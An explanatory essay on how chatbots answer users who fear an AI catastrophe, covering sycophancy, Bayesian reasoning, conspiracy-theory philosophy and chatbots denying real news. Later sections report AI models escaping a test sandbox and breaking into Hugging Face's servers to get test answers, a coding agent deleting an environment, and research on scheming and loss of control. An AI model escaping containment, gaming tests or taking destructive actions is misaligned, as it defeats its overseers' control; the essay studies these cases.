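# How AI assistants should respond when users seek confirmation of catastrophic threat theories

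## What users ask for and the two ways an assistant can fail them

An AI assistant is a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that answers users' messages. Some users describe what they take to be signs of a catastrophe and ask the assistant to confirm that it is happening. In an invented example, a user writes, "My bank's app was down for three hours on Tuesday. That same night all the traffic lights on my road went to flashing red. This morning my phone answered a question I hadn't asked it. An AI has escaped and nobody can control it. I haven't slept. Tell me I'm right."

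This user holds a *threat theory*, a hypothesis that a grave, large-scale danger is present or imminent, whether or not anyone is plotting it. A *conspiracy theory* is a claim that two or more actors secretly coordinated to bring about an outcome of public interest. The example contains no conspiracy theory, because an AI could escape its makers' control without anyone plotting it. If the user added that the AI companies know about the escape and have agreed to keep quiet, the message would contain both kinds of claim. Either could be true without the other, since an AI could escape without a cover-up, and companies could be covering up something much smaller.

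Some writers define conspiracy theories as improbable, so that a claim counts as one only if a better explanation is available. That definition is awkward for an assistant, which would have to decide that a claim is unlikely before classifying it. Some conspiracy theories are also true. People working for Richard Nixon's re-election campaign arranged the Watergate burglary of 1972, and Nixon tried to hide his administration's part in it.

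### What the message contains

The message in the example contains three observations, an explanation of them, and a demand for agreement, and it expresses fear. An assistant that gives one answer to the whole message will get some of it wrong.

The assistant cannot see the traffic lights, but it has no good reason to doubt that they flashed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading scheme that sorts a user's claims before assessing the reply, and separates "unverifiable" personal experiences from "unsupported" claims about the world. The flashing lights are close to the first category. The bank outage is easier to check, since banks usually announce outages and the assistant may be able to look for an announcement. The phone is harder to assess because the user has added an interpretation to the observation that it lit up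 and spoke, concluding that nothing had prompted it. A sensible reply accepts that the lights flashed, checks for a reported bank outage if it can, and asks about the phone.

The user has inferred that an AI escaped, but nobody has observed it. All three observations can be accurate even if that inference is false. But a frightened person who reads "yes, your bank did have an outage on Tuesday" may well take it as confirmation of the whole theory.

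The problem gets worse when the user asks what the AI will do next instead of demanding agreement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, permits Claude to explain the meaning of a tarot card without arguing about whether tarot works, because both sides understand that the answer is given within the practice of tarot. That permission doesn't fit this case well, since this user believes the escape is real and a fluent answer would present it as fact. Anthropic also asks for more care when a question asked within such a framework could lead to harm.

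A user who says "Tell me I'm right" is asking for the assistant's judgment but has already decided what it should be. The assistant can give its judgment without agreeing. Anthropic's document distinguishes sincere assertions, which a speaker puts forward as true, from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. If a novelist wants a line of dialogue confirming that the machines have escaped, the assistant can write it, because the assertion is performative. The user in the example wants a sincere answer. If the assistant would have agreed whatever the facts were, its agreement gives the user no evidence for the theory, even if the theory is true.

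The fear is real whether or not an AI has escaped, so the assistant can respond to it without taking a position on the theory. Anthropic gives a comparable case, in which a person whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not necessarily say that nothing could have been done. It can comfort them without saying anything false, by pointing out that hindsight gives a clarity they did not have at the time and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

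Other users are more determined than frightened, and want to know whether to withdraw their savings or call the police. They need advice about what to do, and there may be useful advice even if the theory is almost certainly false. For example, someone worried about a bank outage can check their balance and call the number on the back of their card.

An assistant that separates a message into parts must still address the uncomfortable ones. When a message contains several claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues grade the whole reply by its worst handling of a safety-critical claim, and they count omitting a relevant concern as a form of endorsement. By that standard, a reply that was kind about the lost sleep and accurate about the bank but did not address the AI would fail.

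### Why assistants lean towards agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the word for a model's tendency to affirm a user's stance even when that conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment. The paper notes that users can convey a stance without stating it, through the framing or tone of a question or through earlier turns of a conversation. In the example message, the user states the stance explicitly.

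One cause is how companies train these models. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its replies and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices and gives each reply a score, called the reward. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies get higher rewards. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the people comparing replies tend to prefer ones that agree with the user, the reward partly measures agreement.

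Shapira and colleagues work out how much such a preference can change a model's replies. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each reply is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard the developers optimise for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model agrees with a false threat theory 30% of the time, and that raters comparing an agreeing reply with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 60% of the time, odds of 3 to 2. Under the standard statistical model of such comparisons, training with β at 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the model agrees 39% of the time. With β at 3, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 cubed, about 3.4, so the model agrees 59% of the time.

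The effect depends heavily on how often the model agreed before optimisation. Had it agreed only 1% of the time, the stronger setting would have raised that to about 3%. Optimisation does the most harm where the model was unsure, and a model is likely to be unsure about claims that something strange happened this week.

Human approval is probably not the whole cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the preference for validating replies in human comparison data is weak, varies between datasets, and is often largest where agreement was appropriate anyway. They also find other sources of pressure towards agreement, including the user profiles that some assistants receive along with a message. They define agreement as sycophantic only when the context called for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count.

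### False alarms and missed threats

A *false alarm* is treating a threat as real when it is not. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had discovered cybersecurity threats that did not exist, and he contacted authorities in the United States and Canada about them.

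A *missed threat* occurs when an assistant dismisses a real threat. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had reached the open internet and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) introduced the event as the kind of thing "once seen only in science fiction". An assistant that had finished its training before then and answered from memory could easily have told a user who described the break-in that it was fictional.

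Sycophancy can produce either error. The user in the example wants confirmation, but another user with the same three observations might write "tell me I'm imagining things", and an assistant that aims to please will agree with both. An assistant can also raise a false alarm without trying to please anyone, by judging the evidence badly.

Eliminating sycophancy would therefore not be enough, and some ways of measuring it cover only half of the problem. The main measure in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scheme counts only failures to challenge a claim that needed challenging. It leaves out the opposite error, strongly challenging a valid claim, which they call "inappropriate pushback", so an assistant that contradicted every user about everything would get a perfect score.

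Changing only how readily an assistant agrees with users reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. At the extremes, the assistant could avoid every false alarm by dismissing all threat theories, or avoid every missed threat by confirming them all. To reduce both kinds of error, it needs to get better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

An assistant's confidence should be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the assistant is right. If a calibrated assistant gives each of many claims a 10% chance, about one in ten will turn out to be true. In most of these conversations, such an assistant would not say "certainly" or "impossible", but it could say "very unlikely", which is often accurate. Calibration is not sufficient, because an assistant that gave every threat theory the same low probability could be well calibrated over a year without helping users distinguish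 the one real threat from the rest.

Anthropic asks for calibration in roughly this sense, with confidence that follows evidence and sound reasoning even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. An assistant should therefore not dismiss a threat theory merely because no agency has announced the threat, or treat an agency's silence as a sign of concealment.

A noncommittal reply such as "There are many perspectives on AI risk" can still lead to either error, because a user who asked a direct question will probably read the vagueness as whichever answer they already expected. In its document, Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers meant to placate people or avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice", classes them as breaches of honesty, and warns against assuming that an unhelpful reply is automatically safe.

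The "dual newspaper test" in the same document is a fairly good check for both errors. The assistant imagines one reporter writing about harm done by AI assistants and another writing about preachy or paternalistic ones, and asks whether its reply would feature in either story. For the example message, the first reporter would be interested in an assistant that told a sleepless person that AI had escaped human control, and the second might write about one that responded to a true report by lecturing the user about misinformation.

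### A reply as a policy

A friend who received the example message would be judging one person, while an assistant may receive similar messages from many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. If only one in a million of them sent a similar message in a given week, 1,200 people would be reading the assistant's reply.

Anthropic concludes that an assistant's decisions about how to respond "are more like policies than individual choices", and suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. It devised the exercise mainly for requests that could be dangerous, such as a question about which household chemicals produce a toxic gas when mixed. Most people who ask that are curious or careful, but a few may mean harm. People who ask about threat theories differ less in their intentions than in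 their knowledge and state of mind. Of 1,000 people who send the example message, many have read something alarming online, some are joking or testing the assistant, and some have not slept for days. Perhaps one works for a power company and has seen something important.

The assistant usually cannot tell which of these users it is talking to, so it needs a reply that works acceptably well for all of them. Mockery might amuse the jokers, but it would be cruel to the person who has not slept, and it would discourage the power company employee from asking again. Telling users to act at once would lead hundreds of people to make phone calls over a bank outage. The same policy can give different replies to different messages. A message with a server log attached, or with a detail that only an insider would know, comes from a different group of users and deserves a different answer.

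Scale also affects how errors are distributed. If 1,200 people each consulted a friend, the friends would make mistakes in both directions, and many of those mistakes would be unrelated. One model consulted 1,200 times tends to make the same mistake each time. A policy of reassuring everyone will seem to work well in almost any week, because no AI will have escaped. In the week when one has, the policy fails everyone at once, and more people than usual will be writing in because a real event gives them something to notice. A policy of confirming everyone's fears instead spreads its harm across all the ordinary weeks.

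An assistant that receives the example message has to estimate how probable an escaped AI is, given only three odd events. It has to look for news that its training did not include, because a real incident could change the estimate completely. Then it decides what to recommend, based on the stakes as well as the probability, and writes the reply. If the user remains unconvinced and keeps writing back, perhaps for hours, the assistant has to keep its assessment until new evidence justifies changing it. Finally, its developers have to test whether it does all of this, and their tests need to include threats that were real.

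## Estimating how likely the threat is from thin evidence

The claim "an AI has escaped and nobody can control it" could mean several things, some far more probable than others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale by Stix and colleagues that grades losses of control by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. The scale runs from an AI doing something unwanted that people soon put right to severe harm that nobody can easily stop.

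The user is claiming that an AI nobody can stop caused this week's events in their town. The assistant should estimate the probability of that claim, rather than the broader claim that some AI somewhere has disobeyed someone. The broader claim is true, since minor cases are common and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more serious one. The assistant should also tell the user which claim it is assessing, because otherwise a remark like "AI systems do sometimes get out of control" will sound like agreement.

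### From a prior to an estimate

Suppose the user's next message contains logs from a home router that show bursts of traffic to unfamiliar addresses at three in the morning. Before weighing the logs, the assistant should list other possible explanations. A television may be sending data to its manufacturer, or a laptop may have ordinary malware. The router may also have logged similar traffic for years before the user first looked.

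The assistant then needs a *prior*, which is the probability it would give the hypothesis before seeing the logs. It also has to estimate how probable such logs would be if the hypothesis were true, and how probable they would be if it were false. The first of these divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the prior with the likelihood ratio. It is simplest when stated in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

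odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The numbers here are illustrative. The prior probability that an uncontrolled AI is at work in the user's town is 1 in 100,000, or odds of 1 to 99,999. Strange router logs have a probability of 0.9 if the AI is there and 0.05 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.05, or 18, so the logs raise the odds to 18 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,600. The user may feel that the logs fit the theory perfectly, and they do fit it well, but the theory is still almost certainly false because it started out so improbable and the logs have other common causes.

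The figure of 0.05 combines all the rival explanations. Suppose that 4% of homes have malware that always produces logs like these, and that in the other 96% the logs look strange 1% of the time. Strange logs then appear in about 5% of homes, and malware accounts for roughly 80% of those. So the logs that raised the probability of an uncontrolled AI from 0.001% to 0.02% also raised the probability of ordinary malware from 4% to about 80%. A reply that only rejected the AI theory would probably leave the user with an infected laptop.

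Now suppose an independent forensic analyst examines the router and finds evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds become 18,000 to 99,999, a probability of about 15%.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if, among homes whose logs already look strange, the analyst's finding is still 1,000 times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. On the figures above, most of those homes have malware, so if malware often leaves the trace the analyst found, the correct ratio is far below 1,000. An analyst who only reread the same logs and agreed that they looked odd would add almost no evidence.

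Nobody knows the prior precisely, so it helps to see how much the answer depends on it.

| Prior | After the router logs | After the forensic finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 64% |

With only the logs, "very unlikely" is accurate in every row, so the assistant can say it without choosing a prior. After the forensic finding, the estimates range from improbable to more likely than not, so the assistant should give a range and explain that the disagreement is about the prior. How much action any of these probabilities would justify also depends on the stakes.

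### Three outages on one day

Another user writes that a bank, an airline and a mobile network all had outages on Tuesday, and concludes that a coordinated attack is under way. The assistant needs to know how often three such outages happen on the same day by chance.

Suppose, again for illustration, that notable outages happen 20 times a month, at random and independently of each other. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability of exactly k outages in a day as e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the daily average, here two-thirds. There would be no outages on 51.3% of days, one on 34.2% and two on 11.4%. Three or more would occur on about 3% of days, or about eleven days a year.

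Over thirty years, chance alone would produce roughly 330 days with three outages. If a coordinated attack that knocks out three services happens once in those thirty years, then a day with three outages has about a 1 in 331 (0.3%) chance of being the day of the attack. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, with a prior of 1 in 11,000 days and a likelihood ratio of 33.

In practice outages are not independent, because many companies rent computing from the same few suppliers and a fault at one supplier can stop several services at once. Clusters are therefore more common than the calculation suggests, and they are weaker evidence of an attack. The fault may sometimes involve AI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how Kiro, an AI coding tool that Amazon's cloud business was using internally, decided to delete and recreate a software environment and caused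 a 13-hour outage. A user who blamed AI for such an outage would be right about the cause, although there was no attack or escape.

Better evidence of an attack would be something that coincidence or a shared supplier rarely produces, such as the same malicious file at three companies with no supplier in common.

### How thin evidence misleads

People write to an assistant on the days when something odd has happened. The user with the router logs might have been just as struck by a flickering screen, a silent phone call or a wrong balance at a cash machine. If there are twenty such oddities, each with an independent 5% chance of happening in an ordinary week, the chance of at least one is 64%. The evidence then amounts to "something odd happened this week", and its likelihood ratio is at most 1.6, because the probability of an oddity can't exceed 100% even if the theory is true. The assistant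 can ask what else the user has been watching for, and for how long.

Counting one source more than once is an equally easy mistake. If the user reads the logs, a friend reads the same logs and a stranger on a forum comments on a screenshot of them, there seem to be three witnesses. Multiplying by 18 for each of them would raise the probability from 0.001% to 5.5%, but all three rely on the same logs, so the correct figure is still 0.02%. News reports that all trace back to one post cause the same problem. An assistant can also make this mistake if it treats its own earlier speculation in the conversation as further support.

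Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. "An AI has escaped, it is testing the banks first, and the companies have agreed to keep quiet" cannot be more probable than "an AI has escaped", because whenever the longer claim is true, the shorter one is too. If one escape in ten would involve banks first, and companies would cover up one in ten of those, the longer story is a hundred times less probable than the shorter one.

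The added detail appeals to people because it lets one story explain more. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, argues that conspiracy theories get much of their appeal from explaining both what the official account explains and the "errant data", the facts that the official account leaves out or seems to contradict. His main example is the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The police stopped Timothy McVeigh, whom a jury later convicted, in a car without visible licence plates, and doubters asked why a capable plotter would have been so careless. Keeley replies that even the best theory should leave some data unexplained, because some data will be wrong.

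*Conspiracy Theories* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) points out that conspiracy theories also leave some facts unexplained, so they rarely explain more than their rivals do. The escaped-AI theory in the first user's message explains the bank, the traffic lights and the phone, but not why other banks worked normally on Tuesday or why an AI in hiding would talk to its victim through a phone.

The user may also treat missing evidence as support for the theory. Suppose that an AI escaping human control would lead to a credible news report within a week 80% of the time. If a week passes without a report, the likelihood ratio is about 0.2, so the odds of an escape fall to about a fifth of what they were. The user might answer that the companies have suppressed the news. Silence is certain under this new theory, so it no longer counts against it. But only one escape in five would go unreported that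 week, so the new theory's prior is a fifth as large and the final odds are about the same.

Keeley observes that believers often read evidence against a conspiracy as evidence for it, and he partly defends the habit. People who investigate a real plot face opponents who hide things, as Richard Nixon did during Watergate and Oliver North did in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, when US officials secretly funded Nicaraguan rebels. Investigators who accepted only theories that the available evidence could refute might have given up too early. Keeley also says that a lack of evidence ought to count in such a theory's favour, but this does not follow. A lack of evidence supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false, and if there is no plot, a lack of evidence is almost certain.

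An escaped AI might also hide. Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe losses of control even after they happen. This possibility makes silence weaker evidence against the theory, because it brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, but it cannot make silence evidence for an escape.

### Where a prior can come from

The assistant can estimate how likely an outage is by counting past ones. The likelihood of uncontrolled AI systems is harder to estimate because there is no long record of past events. The closest thing to one is a study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues of posts on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend, and for related misbehaviour such as ignoring instructions.

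The researchers' search found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with signs of scheming or alarm and included an image or a link to a chat. An inexpensive language model, told to let borderline cases through, passed 183,420 of them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each of those from 0 to 9. A claim with no supporting evidence gets a 2. To get a 5, a post must include a transcript or screenshot that is more plausibly explained by scheming or related misbehaviour than by something mundane. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and they described 698 separate incidents. No incident scored 9. In the only one that scored 8, an AI agent published a blog post shaming the volunteer who had rejected its code. The researchers found no catastrophic incidents.

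About 1 in 200 of the posts that passed the first filter contained credible evidence of scheming. That is a reasonable prior when a user shows the assistant a post about an AI scheming and asks whether the evidence is credible. The prior for a catastrophe has to be much lower, though the study doesn't show how much lower. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate how often AIs scheme, because they have no count of the interactions in which an AI could have schemed but didn't. They also think many incidents go unreported.

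The scoring instructions also affect the result. The researchers told the model to choose the lower of two scores when unsure, and to "default to mundane error" when in doubt about whether something was scheming. This default is a prior, so the figure of 1 in 200 partly reflects a choice the researchers made in advance. That choice suits a study designed to limit false alarms, but an assistant that applied it to every user would miss more threats.

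A prior from this source also goes out of date quickly. The study counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, and the share of filtered posts that scored 5 or more rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. The increase could come from changes in the models, more people using AI agents, or more people reporting incidents. Whatever the cause, an assistant whose training ended in autumn 2025 would have had the wrong figure by spring.

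Experiments are another possible source of evidence. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, which is an AI's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and had results that would carry over to the real world. Uuk and colleagues then labelled each property according to the quality and direction of the evidence. A property is "highly plausible" if the evidence for it is good, "weakly plausible" if that evidence is weaker, and "speculative" if the evidence is very weak or conflicting. If the evidence is against the property, the label ranges from "weakly implausible" to "highly implausible".

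Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. Autonomous replication, the property closest to what the frightened user fears, was rated speculative because the only two studies of it had opposite results.

Uuk and colleagues stress that none of these labels is a probability. Each label describes the evidence about what AI systems can do, and an AI that can do something has not necessarily done it. An assistant that turned "weakly plausible" into "there is a small chance that this is happening to you" would therefore be misusing the review. A weak grade also doesn't mean that a property is rare. Realistic evidence may be unobtainable for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible laboratory would let an AI escape in order to study it. The review covers only systems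 available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the models of 2026 and the July break-in. A real incident of that kind can change a prior more than any of these studies.

The review is most useful for deciding how wide a range of probabilities to consider. When the only two experiments on self-copying disagree, an assistant has no basis for a prior as exact as 1 in 100,000, and should check whether its conclusion would still hold if the prior were ten times higher.

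### Whether conspiracy theories start at a disadvantage

If the user adds that AI companies are hiding the escape, the assistant also needs a prior for the cover-up. Philosophers disagree about whether that prior should be low just because the claim is a conspiracy theory. Generalists think conspiracy theories as a class deserve suspicion before anyone looks at the evidence for a particular one, while particularists think each theory should be judged on its own evidence. *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) argues against particularism but describes it as the dominant view among philosophers.

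Keeley looked for a test that would separate unwarranted conspiracy theories from the rest, and concluded that no list of features can identify them in advance. Unwarranted theories typically contradict an official account, assume wicked intentions, link events that seem unrelated, concern closely guarded secrets and rely on errant data. Watergate and Iran-Contra also fit this whole description, and both were real conspiracies.

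Keeley does find a fault that appears over time. Believers first suspect a few agents in one government bureau. When other investigators and the press fail to confirm the plot, believers have to suppose that these people have joined it. Each addition makes the theory less believable, and eventually believers must distrust so many institutions that they have little reason left to believe anything. This criticism applies to theories that have survived many failed investigations, so it is little help in judging a cover-up that supposedly began recently.

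Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, defends particularism but grants that suspicion is justified when a theory has persisted without gaining evidence, repeats an older story that turned out to be unfounded, is fantastical, or requires silence from people who would gain a lot and lose little by talking. This is what Dentith calls weak suspicion, which permits someone to treat a theory as unwarranted for now but does not show that it is false. For example, many investigations have failed to support claims that climate scientists exaggerate their findings, but climate scientists could start exaggerating tomorrow, and new evidence that they had done so would deserve a fresh look.

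Weak suspicion is useful mainly because people lack the time to investigate everything. An assistant has less reason to rely on it, since it can look into one more claim in seconds.

In *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, Dentith (2016) questions whether conspiracy theories are improbable to begin with, and argues that the usual claim that they are depends on how people define "conspiracy" and "conspiracy theory". A great many theories about people plotting in secret are true, but few of those count as conspiracy theories if the label covers only theories that respectable opinion has rejected.

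Cassam (2023), in *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?*, prefers a narrower definition, in which conspiracy theories are speculative, contrary to received opinion, extravagantly complicated, largely the work of amateurs and immune to counter-evidence. Cassam considers such theories suspect and unlikely to be true, though not false by definition. The reporters who exposed Watergate had a source inside the government, and Cassam contrasts them with amateurs who connect clues from a distance. Cassam also argues that some theories, such as antisemitic ones, exist to incite hatred, and that weighing them as serious explanations misses their purpose. Even so, Cassam thinks people can start out suspicious of conspiracy theories and still examine them one at a time.

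Cassam and Dentith disagree about which past cases should set the prior in Bayes' rule. An assistant that followed Cassam would ask how often speculative, amateur theories that resist counter-evidence have proved true, and would start with a very low prior. One that followed Dentith would ask how often companies like these have hidden accidents like this one, and its prior might be considerably higher. Dentith's comparison uses more information about the case, so it is better when the assistant knows enough to make it. Cassam's is a reasonable fallback when the user offers only a suspicion. Neither gives a prior of zero, so strong enough evidence could still make the theory probable.

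An assistant that takes Cassam's approach could count the same weakness twice, by lowering the prior because the theory rests on amateur speculation and then giving the user's evidence a low likelihood ratio for the same reason. It should also apply the suspicion only to the cover-up and leave the prior for the escape unchanged, however much the rest of the message sounds like a conspiracy theory.

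### How long a cover-up could last

A common reason for giving cover-ups a low prior is that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a mathematical model. Let N be the number of people who know the secret and p the probability that any one of them exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats φ as a yearly rate of exposure, so the probability that the secret is out after t years is

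L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it emerged. PRISM involved up to 30,000 people and stayed secret for six years, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. The FBI case gives a value about 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest value to be generous to the conspirators.

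Even so, large plots are exposed quickly in the model. Faking the moon landings would have involved 411,000 people if everyone at NASA had known, and the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in under four years. To keep that chance below 5% for ten years, a plot could include no more than about 1,250 people. The original paper contained a mathematical error about groups that shrink over time. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed it out within days in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*, and the results for groups of constant size did not change.

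The more serious objections concern the numbers that go into the model. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could sample only exposed secrets, since nobody can list the ones still hidden. The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so the study itself was hardly secret. Hagen also reports Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators, although the model is about conspirators who leak.

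Hagen's most damaging criticism is that Grimes counts whole workforces as conspirators, when a faked moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth. With 411 people instead of 411,000, the model takes nearly 1,800 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. But Grimes also counted whole workforces when estimating p, which partly answers the criticism. If only one employee in a hundred knew about PRISM, the true value of p is about a hundred times higher, and the two overcounts roughly cancel. They don't cancel if a much smaller share of the workforce knew the secret in the supposed plot than in Grimes's three cases.

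The model offers little reassurance about a new threat theory. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross examines several versions of the argument that somebody would have talked and finds that none of them rules out a small conspiracy that doesn't need to recruit more people. Suppose that 500 employees of an AI company knew about an escape. The chance that one of them would expose it within a week is about 0.004% with Grimes's preferred value of p, and only 0.2% with the highest of the three values. A week without a leak should therefore barely change the assistant's estimate.

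A company can also be silent for a week without covering anything up. As Shaffer Shane and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident.

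## Checking for real events the assistant has not heard of

The estimates so far used only the assistant's existing knowledge. That is not enough for an event like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which is not in the training data of a model trained earlier. More careful reasoning about priors would not have helped such a model much, because the decisive evidence was on web pages it had not read.

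### Why a true event can look invented

A model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, its *training cutoff*. It gets no newer information unless it searches or someone provides it. *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of how well models check facts, found that accuracy dropped sharply when models judged claims about events after their training cutoff.

Models may be unable to identify exactly where their knowledge ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the cutoff dates companies publish are unreliable and that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past them. A model's release date is a firmer limit, since most companies do not change a model after releasing it.

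An assistant will have no memory of a claimed event dated after its training cutoff, whether or not the event happened. Not having heard of it is therefore not evidence either way and should not change the assistant's estimate of whether it happened. But chatbots have often treated that ignorance as proof that the user was wrong.

### Chatbots that denied real news

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a night raid on Caracas. A few hours later, WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* put the same question about the raid to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also asked Perplexity, an AI search service. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, adds that it blamed the user's confusion on "sensational headlines" and "social media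 misinformation". Perplexity also denied the capture. Claude did not confirm the capture at first, but then searched the web and corrected itself. Gemini answered correctly.

WIRED said wrong answers were expected from models with old training data, and the cutoff for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this explanation. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably got the answer wrong the first time because it had not searched. Searching takes time and computing power, so automated systems decide which questions need it.

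Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and might therefore have used less computing power on it. Using less computing power on flagged questions is a bad rule for threat theories. A claim about last night seems strange partly because the model's information is old, and a search can provide newer information.

Showing the model evidence does not always help. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, but he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model accused him of using AI to fake the articles and pictures he showed it, and listed the "dead giveaways". Storyboard18, an Indian business news site, reports that once Karpathy turned search on, the model checked the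 headlines and apologised. An assistant has some reason to trust its own search over a user's screenshot, which could be forged. But Gemini 3 treated its inability to check the articles as evidence that they were forged.

These denials can also occur months after an event. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026) reproduces an exchange from 22 April 2026 in which ChatGPT insisted that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, more than a hundred days after he took office.

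### How resisting false claims can become resisting true ones

Developers have good reasons to train models not to give in when a user insists on something false, but some of that training also makes models worse at accepting corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, asked four small open models questions with known answers, then either challenged the model's answer without evidence or supplied a reference note supporting the correct answer.

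In one case, a Llama model trained to stand firm on a set of fact-checking questions abandoned correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its wrong answers about 50 points less often. On questions about more obscure subjects, the same training made the same model better at both. Training for both goals together reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Even before any of this training, all four models corrected themselves less often when the note's contents followed the words "I think" than when the researchers presented them as a reference note. The average difference was between 7 and 15 points. A user reporting a real emergency will usually write in the less persuasive "I think" form.

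Larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models switched to an answer that someone else suggested. The models had first answered half of the questions wrong, and for those the suggested answer was correct. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus 5 far ahead but would not show that it also resists correction from good sources. In the same study, instructions that warned models against deferring to users also made them less responsive to other sources, which the instructions did not mention.

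Giving models more room to reason may help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that sycophancy and self-correction rose and fell together when models could not finish their reasoning. When models could finish, the two no longer did so, and self-correction became the larger effect.

Most of the questions in these experiments had settled answers, which a model could have learned in training. A model that sticks to its first answer on such a question will at least sometimes be relying on facts it learned, but its training gives it no facts about last week's news to rely on.

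### The July 2026 break-in

According to Reuters reporting quoted by the newsletter Platformer, OpenAI's models began escaping on 9 July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11 July. The models had found a way out of a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI later concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test.

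Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, according to the security company Bitdefender. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and said the company did not know which model was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI said the models were two of its own, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on both for the test.

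Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI mentioned it, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Having a source besides OpenAI matters because some sceptics quoted by ABC News thought OpenAI benefited from making its technology seem frightening.

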